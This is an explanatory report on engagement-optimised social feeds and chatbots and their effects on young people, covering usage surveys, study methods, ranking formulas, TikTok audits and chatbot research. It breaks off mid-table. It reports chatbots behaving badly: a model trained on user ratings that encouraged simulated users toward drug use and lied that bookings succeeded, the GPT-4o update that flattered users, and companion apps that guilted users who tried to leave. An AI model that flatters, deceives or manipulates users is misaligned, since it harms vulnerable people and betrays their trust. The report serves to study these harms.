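# Engagement-Optimised Feeds and Chatbots: Addiction, Harm to Young People and the Regulatory Response

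## What are engagement-optimised feeds and chatbots, and what would show that they harm young people?

An engagement-optimised service is an online service that its operator adjusts to increase engagement, measured by time spent, clicks, replies and return visits. The best-known examples are the feeds of social media apps such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and critics have more recently said that some chatbots are optimised in the same way. Parents, researchers, regulators and courts disagree about whether these services make young people's use compulsive and whether that use damages their health.

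A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a user sees on opening an app such as TikTok. Software called a recommender system selects and orders the items, using predictions of how that user will react to each one. These predictions rest largely on what the user watched or skipped before, so two classmates who open TikTok at the same moment see different videos.

A chatbot writes its own replies instead of selecting other people's posts, as a feed does. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions and help with most kinds of task. An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker builds or markets as a friend, partner or character. Replika is one example. Another is Character.AI, where users talk to fictional personas that they or other users have created. Teenagers can also confide in ChatGPT, so the distinction depends partly on how someone uses the chatbot,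 which makes some of the usage figures below hard to interpret.

Most feeds are free to use and make money from advertising. Each extra minute of scrolling lets the company show more advertisements and collect more behavioural data for its predictions. Advertisers also want to know where people spend their time. *US Teen Digital Habits 2026* (Flores-Marquez, 2026), a market-research report for brands, forecasts that US teenagers will spend 1 hour 18 minutes a day on TikTok this year, more than on any other platform. Many chatbot companies sell subscriptions, so their revenue depends less directly on use. A subscriber usually pays the same fee however much they use the chatbot, while the company pays for the computing power behind each reply, so it gains most from customers who come back just often enough to renew. Companies that offer a free version have another reason to encourage a habit,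 because regular users are the most likely to pay for higher limits. Both business models give a company a motive to raise engagement, but that motive is only weak evidence of what its engineers did.

### How much young people use them

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) has the clearest recent figures on US teenagers. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and weighted the results to match the national population.

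| Service | Use it daily | Use it "almost constantly" |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 76% | 17% |
| TikTok | 61% | 21% |
| Instagram | 55% | 12% |
| Snapchat | 46% | 12% |
| Facebook | 20% | 3% |

36% of teenagers said they used at least one of the five platforms almost constantly. Most of these figures have changed little since 2022, but almost constant use of TikTok rose from 16% to 21%.

These numbers count all visits to an app, including visits that don't involve the feed. A teenager may open Snapchat all day to message friends and hardly look at anything a recommender system chose. *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports that children mainly used TikTok and Instagram for scrolling and short videos, but Snapchat and WhatsApp for communication. So the TikTok row is probably a better guide to feed use than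 the Snapchat row.

Estimates of how long young people spend on screens depend on what researchers count. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that campaigns on children's media, surveyed 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17 and estimated that a typical teenager has about eight hours of entertainment screen time a day, including television and games. The Survey Center on American Life (2026), part of the American Enterprise Institute think tank, estimated that 13- to 17-year-olds spend an average of at least 2.8 hours a day on social media alone.

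European children report similar habits. For *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media*, the research network EU Kids Online surveyed 29,169 children aged 9 to 16 in 19 countries between April 2025 and April 2026. According to the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, 72% of those surveyed watch videos on social media every day and 77% communicate with friends online every day, but only 13% create or edit digital content daily. In the UK, Ofcom found that children aged 8 to 14 spend the equivalent of one day a week online, and those aged 15 to 17 spend two days.

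Chatbots have spread quickly. In the autumn of 2025, Faverio and Sidoti found that 64% of US teenagers had used one and about three in ten did so daily, including 16% who did so several times a day or almost constantly. ChatGPT was the most widely used, at 59%, compared with 23% for Gemini. A year later, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which presents results from the Common Sense Media census, reported that 77% of teenagers had used a chatbot or companion in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. It also reported that 36% of nine-year-olds had tried one, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be 13. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between 64% and 77% is not a reliable measure of growth.

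Figures for companions differ much more. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), from Common Sense Media, reports that 72% of 1,060 US teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so a few times a month or more. The 72% is not the share who have an artificial friend, because it includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once, and the survey's definition included using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion. Narrower questions produce far smaller numbers. Faverio and Sidoti found that 9% of US teenagers had used Character.AI. That figure may now be out of date, because the company banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, just after the Pew survey, as Robb, a researcher at Common Sense Media, notes in a presentation on companions. Jungco (2026), in *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows*, reports that 12% of US teenagers had turned to AI for emotional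 support, and Ofcom found that 11% of UK children aged 8 to 17 had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". It seems safe to conclude that most American teenagers use chatbots and that a minority, perhaps a large one, sometimes use them for company or comfort.

### Three separate claims

People who say that an app hooks children and damages them are making three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the company tunes its service to maximise use. The second is that this tuning makes use compulsive, so that young people carry on when they want to stop. The third is that the resulting use causes harm, such as lost sleep or depression. Whether compulsive use should be called "addiction" is a separate dispute.

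If an internal memo showed that a company had set its engineers a target of more minutes per user, that would establish that the company tuned its app for engagement. It would not establish whether the engineers succeeded or, if they did, whether they did it by weakening users' control or by offering videos that users were glad to have seen. If researchers then showed that many teenagers struggle to put the app down, the cause might be the ranking, but it might also be the friends who use the app, since people can check a plain messaging app compulsively too. And a habit that is hard to break may still do little damage to someone's health, depending on what it displaces.

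An app can also harm a child who does not use it compulsively. A child who spends ten minutes a day on it can come across a video that encourages self-harm. A finding that social media is not addictive would therefore not show that it is safe.

Survey results on AI show how easily claims about compulsion, product design and harm can be confused. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, one in five of those who used AI, and 42% of daily users, said that going without it for a month would be somewhat or very hard. The report presents this as a sign of dependency, which it may be, but a student who would miss a homework aid could give the same answer as one who could not stop chatting. In the survey, 48% of young AI users relied on it for schoolwork at least weekly. The survey also counted every form of AI, including the summaries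 at the top of search results. The answers are therefore weak evidence about compulsion, and almost none about how companies tune chatbots or whether chatbots cause harm.

Enjoyment is another imperfect clue. In a survey by the Youth AI Safety Institute, only 11% of the teenagers who use AI in their free time said they enjoy it "a lot". Across all ages surveyed, just 4% named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube. Frequent use with little enjoyment could be a sign of compulsion, but the institute suggests that young people may simply treat AI as a tool.

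### What different kinds of study can show

A correlational study measures use and wellbeing in a group of people and checks whether the two are related. This kind of study costs little, can cover whole countries, and is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate further, but it cannot show causation on its own. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. AI use might make children lonelier, lonely children might turn to AI, or something else, such as a move to a new school, might cause both. Common Sense Media says that a single survey cannot decide between these explanations.

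The wording of a survey question can create part of the link between AI use and poor mental health. The JED Foundation, a US mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students and found worse mental health among those who used AI when in emotional distress. Some link was close to inevitable, since only students who are distressed at least occasionally can belong to that group. The charity's head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data leave it unclear whether AI contributes to the distress or students already in distress seek out AI.

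Official summaries sometimes treat a link as proof of cause. The European Commission's *Child safety online* (2026) presented a survey from across the EU as proof of a "significant impact" on the health of young people who spend too long on screens and social media. "Impact" is a claim about cause, and a survey taken at one moment can confirm only a link. The same survey, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU panel warns of shocking adolescent screen time habits, mental health risks*, found that people who started using social media before age 10 spent 7.5 hours a day on screens at weekends, compared with 5.7 hours for those who started after 14. Early access may have led to the heavier use, but it's also quite plausible that parents who allow an account at nine set looser limits on screens in general.

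Longitudinal studies, which follow the same children over time, can show which change came first. If heavier use in one year tends to precede lower mood in the next, and low mood does not precede heavier use, then the idea that unhappy children simply scroll more becomes less convincing. Researchers can also compare each child with that same child in other years, which removes the influence of anything stable, such as family background or temperament. This does not remove the influence of things that change. A child who falls out with friends in March may spend more time online in April and feel worse by June, and the data will look as though the app caused the low mood. Yearly questionnaires will also miss an effect that lasts for a few days.

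In a natural experiment, an event outside users' control changes one group's access to a service but not another's. The service might reach some towns before others, or a law might restrict it in one country but not in the country next door. Researchers then compare the changes in the two groups. If average wellbeing falls by 0.3 points where the service arrives and by 0.2 points where it does not, the estimated effect is the difference, a fall of 0.1 points. This can support a causal conclusion about whole communities, including effects on children who never use the service but whose friends do. The conclusion depends on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, and nobody can fully check this. The result may also date quickly, since a study of social media from before personalised video feeds is weak evidence about those feeds.

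Randomised trials deal with that assumption by assigning people by lottery. Researchers might assign half of a group of volunteers to give up an app for a month and let the rest carry on. With enough people, the two halves will be alike on average in every other respect, so a later difference in mood is good evidence that the assignment caused it. But the volunteers know which half they are in, and those who expect to feel better may report that they do. Teenagers with the least control over their use may refuse to join or may drop out. Most trials are too short to detect harm that builds up over years, and researchers cannot ethically run the most direct test, which would be to assign children to heavy use. A further problem specific to social media is that a teenager who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still on the app, so a trial of individuals could give the opposite result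 to one in which whole classes quit together.

Even a good trial of quitting provides little evidence about the first two claims, because it compares some use with less use. To learn what the tuning does, researchers would have to compare two versions of the same service, for example one with personalised ranking and one without, and measure both how long people use each version and how well they control their use. Companies are best placed to run such comparisons because they can show different versions to different users.

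### How big is an effect?

Studies measure mood and symptoms on different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD) to compare the size of the differences they find. The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. The effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In the Common Sense Media survey, daily AI users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and children who never used AI rated theirs at 8.5. If the standard deviation were 2 points, that gap of 0.6 would be an effect size of 0.3 SD. Despite its name, an effect size from a correlational study like this one measures the gap but doesn't show what caused it.

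A difference of 0.1 SD is small. If scores for symptoms of depression follow the usual bell curve, a rise of 0.1 SD moves a teenager from the middle, the 50th percentile, to about the 54th. Few people would notice such a change in one child, but it can still matter across a population. Suppose that doctors treat teenagers as needing care if they score above a threshold that 5% exceed. If everyone's score rises by 0.1 SD, about 6.1% will exceed it. In a country with four million teenagers, that is roughly 45,000 more of them.

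The average shift is also 0.1 SD if one teenager in ten gets worse by a full standard deviation, enough to move from the 50th percentile to the 84th, and the other nine do not change. If some teenagers are harmed and others benefit, the average can even be zero. Researchers therefore look at groups separately. The Survey Center on American Life's *A Digital Divide in American Adolescence* found that girls who were more active on social media were less optimistic and less satisfied with school. Boys showed no such pattern, so a single figure for all teenagers would have understated the link for girls. Researchers still have to show in the data that a badly affected minority exists, preferably after naming the groups they plan to check, because anyone who divides a sample in enough ways will find some group that looks worse off by chance.

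## How does a feed learn what keeps a young person watching?

The claim about tuning is the easiest of the three to check, because X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code. It released a version in January 2026. In August it added the parameters that set how much each kind of reaction counts, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Slashdot. Most large feeds use the same basic method, though the details differ. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, cite a 2021 report that TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

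### How the system ranks posts

A platform holds too many posts to examine each time someone opens the app, so it first runs a quick search for a manageable number of candidates. These are typically recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that people with a similar history have watched.

A slower model then predicts how this user would react to each candidate. On X, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the model works from the user's past likes, replies, profile visits and time spent, as well as from the accounts they have blocked or muted. It estimates the probability of each of many actions, such as replying, sharing, following the author or watching more than half of a video. The system combines these predictions into a single number:

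score = sum of (weight × predicted reaction)

The company sets each reaction's weight according to how much it values that reaction. Suppose a video app gives 1 point per like, 5 per comment and 0.02 per second watched, and has to choose between two videos.

| Predicted reaction | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 |
| Comment | 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 | 0.03 × 5 = 0.15 |
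| Seconds watched | 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 | 25 × 0.02 = 0.50 |
| **Score** | **0.39** | **0.69** |

Video B ranks first even though fewer people like it, and most of its lead comes from watch time. The engineers could put A first without changing any predictions by making a like worth more than 6 points.

X's actual weights include 0.5 for a like and 0.004 for each second of viewing, according to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. At these weights, 125 seconds of predicted viewing adds as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. The blog post warns against treating this as an exchange rate, because the effect also depends on how the predictions are distributed.

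Weights can also be negative. X predicts whether a user will mute the author, report the post or tap "not interested". If the invented app subtracted 20 points for "not interested", and predicted a 2% chance of that response to B and no chance for A, B's score would fall to 0.29, below A's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of the code Twitter released in 2023, welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because users could improve their feeds by teaching the system what they didn't want. Young people don't seem to find this easy. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) includes a poll of 1,000 people in France aged 13 to 25, in which 69% had tried to avoid harmful content on social media but only one in five said they had succeeded. Almost half did not know that platforms personalise what they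 see.

After some final adjustments, the posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. On X, one adjustment is for "exploration", which generally means including some posts whose appeal is uncertain in order to find out how the user reacts.

The app adds each watch, skip and like to the user's history, which can change its next predictions within minutes. The company also retrains the model from time to time on the reactions of all its users, to improve its predictions for everyone. If an unhappy 13-year-old watches an unhappy video to the end, the system may predict that she will watch another, so it can show her more of them without an engineer deciding that it should. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an earlier analysis of real TikTok data which found that 30% to 50% of recommendations were personalised, and that likes and follows had the largest influence.

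### How quickly a teenager's feed can narrow

Outsiders cannot see TikTok's predictions, so researchers open test accounts under a false identity, use them in a fixed way and record which posts appear. In July and August 2025, Amnesty International did this with three accounts registered as 13-year-olds in France. A researcher watched every post about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else.

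All three accounts received sad videos in the first five minutes, before the researcher had signalled any preference. After 15 to 20 minutes, videos about mental health filled almost all of each feed, and up to half of the videos were sad or depressive. Two accounts received posts expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did in under three hours. Amnesty has asked the European Commission to include these results in its investigation of TikTok.

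The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, ran a similar test for its 2026 report *The Looks Trap*. Its researchers opened six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the US, the UK and Ireland, then paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building. The group's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that one account received harmful "looksmaxxing" content, which promotes drastic ways of changing one's looks, within eight minutes. Faisal (2026), in a news article on the investigation, reports that by the second hour seven in ten recommended posts concerned body image or looksmaxxing, and one in four broke TikTok's rules.

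The group also reports that recommendations of suicide and self-harm content rose 19-fold. The rise came after the researchers had begun to simulate worsening anxiety, so it shows how strongly the feed responded to a change in behaviour, not whether it would have drifted that way by itself. Its significance also depends on how many such posts the feed recommended to begin with. In 2022 the same organisation, then called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reported in *TikTok bombards teens with self harm and eating disorder content within minutes* that its test accounts received harmful content every 39 seconds. The new report found a post that broke TikTok's rules every 29 seconds in the second hour, but "harmful" and "against the rules" are different measures, so the two figures can't show whether the feed has become worse.

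TikTok said that the 2026 experiment did not reflect how real teenagers use the app and that six accounts are very few. Both objections have some merit. Amnesty does not assume that its researcher behaved like a typical user. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), another audit of minors' accounts on TikTok, acknowledges that its test accounts were new and had one interest each, whereas real adolescents usually have several. A child who lingers on sad videos probably also lingers on football and jokes, so their feed would probably narrow less.

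Some teenagers describe the same path. Maëlle, an 18-year-old whom Amnesty interviewed, joined TikTok for funny videos and became attached to a song about the singer's dark moments. Within weeks, by her estimate, up to three-quarters of her feed was about mental health struggles. She had already begun to harm herself, and Amnesty found her through a group of families who are suing TikTok, so her account cannot show how common this is or what the feed caused.

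The audits are good evidence that TikTok's system can concentrate a 13-year-old's feed on distressing material in under an hour if the account consistently lingers on it. TikTok says it has measures to prevent such concentration on topics including sadness and weight loss, but they failed for these accounts. Registering as a child may also make little difference. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reported preliminary results showing minimal differences between what accounts set up as young people and accounts set up as adults received. None of these tests show whether a narrower feed keeps a teenager watching for longer, because the test accounts follow a script and don't stop watching out of boredom.

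### How interface features affect the decision to stop

Ranking determines what comes next, while the app's design affects whether the user stops to consider leaving. Older websites divided their content into pages, and readers had to choose at the bottom of each one whether to click for more. Infinite scroll removes that stopping point by loading new posts before the user reaches the end. Autoplay goes further by making continuing the default, so the user has to act to stop.

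Notifications give users who have left the app a reason to come back at a moment the company has chosen. Streaks give them a reason to return every day. Snapchat, for example, counts the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged snaps. The longer the streak has lasted, the more a user loses by skipping a day, and the friend loses the streak too. Visible like counts give people a reason to keep checking their posts.

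Apps also offer tools meant to limit use, such as reminders to take a break. Horváth (2026), in *A közösségi oldalak gyerekvédelmi funkcióinak 60 százaléka elbukott egy független teszten*, describes an independent test of 86 safety features for teenagers on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The researchers judged that 51 either did not work properly or were too hard for a child to find, and that tools against compulsive use were among the worst. The platforms dispute several findings.

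Critics often compare feeds to slot machines. The comparison draws on the work of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who found in the mid-twentieth century that animals kept responding at a high rate when food came after an unpredictable number of responses, and persisted long after the food stopped. A feed is similar in that a user can't know whether the next swipe will bring something dull or wonderful. Servane Mouton, a neurologist whom Amnesty interviewed, likens social media use to "chasing after dopamine shots". This is her interpretation, and the animal experiments did not involve feeds.

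The comparison also has a weakness, because a recommender system tries to remove dull videos, and the better it does this, the less intermittent the rewards become. People might keep scrolling because the good videos are unpredictable or because there are so many of them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show two groups equally good videos, spread evenly for one group and irregularly for the other. Likes and notifications fit the comparison better, because someone who has just posted a photo doesn't know whether the next check will bring a reaction. Experiments that switch off individual features provide separate evidence, which is also relevant to policy.

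### Watching more than one wants to

Ranking by engagement assumes that people watch what they want to watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models mathematically what happens when that assumption is false. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

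In the model each user has an impulsive self and a considered self, and only the considered self's wishes count as the user's real interests. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves straight on to the next one. Only when it doesn't can the considered self decide whether to leave. Four quantities determine the outcome:

- *p* is the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue, which the authors call "moreishness".
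- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *v* is the average value of an item while the considered self wants it.
- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise do in the time each item takes.

If the user opens the app at all, the averages for a session are:

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

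The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the overrun. The following illustrative figures use v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Type of feed | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (q ≈ 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but one removes most of the user's benefit and the other increases it. A company that measured only session length would count them as equal successes. If it kept raising *p*, engagement would keep rising until *p* passed about 0.83, when the benefit would turn negative and the user would abandon the app. Kleinberg and his co-authors prove that, when only moreishness changes, the feed with the highest engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

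The company in this model wants to make its users happy and still goes wrong, because it can observe only their behaviour. But engagement isn't always bad in the model, because when moreish content is also more enjoyable, raising *p* can help users up to a point, beyond which it harms them. Whether autoplay helps or harms also depends on the content. The model assumes that users correctly foresee how far they will overrun. A 13-year-old who underestimates this would presumably keep opening the app after it had stopped being worth the time.

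### What users say about the posts they get

In the model, engagement and users' wishes can diverge, and Milli and colleagues measured whether they did on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking system would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

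Users rated the algorithm's choices only slightly higher overall than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, and rated its political tweets lower than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

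Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a more recent study with a similar result. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. X was more likely to promote a post into the "For You" feed if it conflicted with the user's values than if it agreed with them. This is a less direct measure than asking users what they want, since people may sensibly choose to read views they dislike. Both studies concern a platform with a lot of political argument, and Milli and colleagues recruited only adults, so neither shows how well TikTok serves a 14-year-old who watches dance videos.

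### Does engagement reflect value after all?

Companies reply that people spend time on things they value, and that ranking also uses user surveys and long-term measures, such as whether people keep coming back. The first claim is partly right. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, so engagement is some guide to what people want.

Surveys could correct some of the errors, but companies get few answers. One of Amnesty's test accounts built up a history of up to 387 videos in three to four hours, far more than a teenager would answer survey questions about. A company can train a model to predict the missing answers and add that prediction to the score, but the effect depends on how much weight the company gives it. Milli and colleagues say that platforms rarely observe users' stated preferences and still optimise mainly for engagement.

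Return visits are a better measure than session length, because in Kleinberg's model the considered self decides whether to open the app. But even a small benefit is enough to bring a user back. The user in the table whose benefit has fallen from 5 to 1 returns just as the others do. Milli and colleagues had expected a company that tests its ranking for retention to end up with a feed that left people happier and less angry. Readers of the ranked feed felt happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, by 0.27 SD.

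Ranking by what people say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets by stated preference, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared. A company could resolve much of this dispute by publishing how users' survey answers changed when it raised or lowered the weight on watch time. Outsiders have had to rely instead on audits and internal documents that emerged in US court cases.

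## How does a chatbot come to be optimised for engagement?

A chatbot's developer can adjust more than a feed's operator can, including how warm a reply sounds and whether it ends with a question. Engagement can shape these choices in several ways. The developer can train the chatbot on users' ratings, or build a second model that predicts which reply will keep someone talking. The developer can also test new versions on some users and release the one they use more, or add features that give people a reason to come back, such as a persona or a memory of earlier chats.

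### Predicting which reply keeps a user talking

The most detailed public example comes from Chai Research, which runs a companion app whose users talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how the company made these characters more engaging, and describes engagement as the critical property of a social chatbot.

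They started with GPT-J, a language model (the kind of software that generates a chatbot's text), and trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversation data had made its replies bland. They then built a reward model, a smaller model that scores the chatbot's latest reply based on the conversation so far. The company's logs recorded what users did after each reply, so nobody had to label replies by hand. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept writing and bad if the conversation ended there. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one.

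Each time a user sent a message, GPT-J produced four possible replies and the app showed the one with the highest score. A feed ranks posts in much the same way, except that the app ranked the chatbot's own drafts.

The researchers measured the effect with an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to separate groups of users. They tried three reward models on new users for 30 days and compared the results with the same chatbot without a reward model.

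| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% rise would bring that to about 13%.

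The reward model that predicted only whether users would keep writing lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Avoiding replies that people disliked increased the number of returning users by about twice as much. This fits Kleinberg's model of feeds, in which a user's impulsive self prolongs a session but their considered self decides whether to open the app again. With other settings, the company raised average conversation length by up to 70%.

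Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they find a chatbot captivating, and they did not test whether users were glad to have spent the extra time. Their work is strong evidence that one company tuned its chatbot for engagement and succeeded, but it offers little evidence about what companies do now, with far more capable models.

### Training on users' ratings

Chai used its reward model's scores to choose between drafts and left GPT-J itself unchanged. A developer can also use such scores to change the chatbot's model, through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using several "reward signals", and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful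 and safe, and whether users like it. As with a feed, the result depends heavily on the weight the company gives each signal.

Thumbs-up ratings are an attractive training signal because users supply them for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what could go wrong when a chatbot is trained on such ratings. They had one language model play the users and rate the replies, then trained another, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the ratings. In one set of conversations, the simulated users said they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up to replies that encouraged them. Llama already had safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging these users. In another set, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the trained model falsely reported that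 the booking had gone through.

The researchers then repeated the drug-type conversations with only 2% of the simulated users rewarding harmful encouragement. The trained model gave those users harmful encouragement and nearly everyone else appropriate advice. The background text offered cues by implying that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers found the same pattern without that description. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not reveal the change.

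Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot then started to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they designed the ratings to reward harm. Their experiments therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how many people give them. Even so, 2% of a service's users could be millions of people, and a company that looked only at averages could easily miss harm to them.

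### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder version of this problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update included fresher data, changes to memory and an added reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

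OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably made the shift larger.

OpenAI's checks before the launch also failed. It ran an A/B test that looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. The automated tests looked good too, but none of the ones OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

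The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who welcomed the company's account but called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

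This is OpenAI's own account, and nothing in it suggests that anyone set out to make people spend longer on ChatGPT. ChatGPT could become optimised for engagement without that intention, because ratings and A/B tests both favour replies that please people in the moment, and OpenAI had no measure that reliably counted against such replies.

### Personas, memory and other features

Companion apps usually give the chatbot a name and a personality, and many give it a voice, which gives the user someone to return to. Memory lets the chatbot refer to an argument the user had last week, which a rival app couldn't do. When the chatbot messages the user first, the message works like an app notification but appears to come from a friend.

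There is much less evidence about these features than about training. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. It found the same pattern after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience. This is only a correlation, and people who are already attached to a chatbot would probably write more anyway. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect.

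### When the user says goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play a user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss or ignored the goodbye.

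| App | Carried advertising | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. The authors had expected Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, to behave differently.

They conclude that some apps exploit users' goodbyes to keep them talking. The replies alone aren't enough to establish that, because a clingy character might also come from the fiction a model was trained on or from the user who wrote the persona. Chai doesn't fit any simple explanation, because it carried advertising and had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations two years earlier, yet it had the lowest share of the five.

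The effect on users is clearer because the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They randomly varied the chatbot's reply. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Guilt, pressure and pretending to grab the user's arm also kept people chatting, but less effectively, with averages of 0.9 to 1.6 messages.

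Such replies raised engagement by up to 14 times in the study, partly because the starting point was so low. The largest gain in time was under a minute and a half. The reasons people stayed are more worrying. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, while enjoyment did not. In a sample of those who kept writing, 75% said again that they wanted to leave, and many were simply being polite to the chatbot.

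This is good evidence that a reply can keep people in a conversation against their stated wishes, at least briefly. It isn't evidence of compulsive use, and all the participants were adults talking to a companion they had just met. The tactics also have limited opportunity to work, since users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of the conversations in three other datasets the study examined. They may even drive customers away, because in a further experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

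### Do current models encourage dependence?

Several research groups tested this in 2026. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to play four adults who grew steadily more attached to the chatbot being tested, in conversations of up to 12 exchanges. Claude then scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment. Grok 4.1 Fast told a simulated user who was handing over decisions, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here".

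*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests the first reply in a conversation. It uses 969 opening messages, a third of them real messages to ChatGPT and the rest adapted from real ones. It counts how often models break rules against behaviour such as flattery, posing as human, replacing human relationships and prolonging the conversation. Lower scores are better on both tests.

| Developer | Singh and colleagues: average score, 0 to 3 | Huang and colleagues: rules broken, newest model tested |
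|---|---|---|
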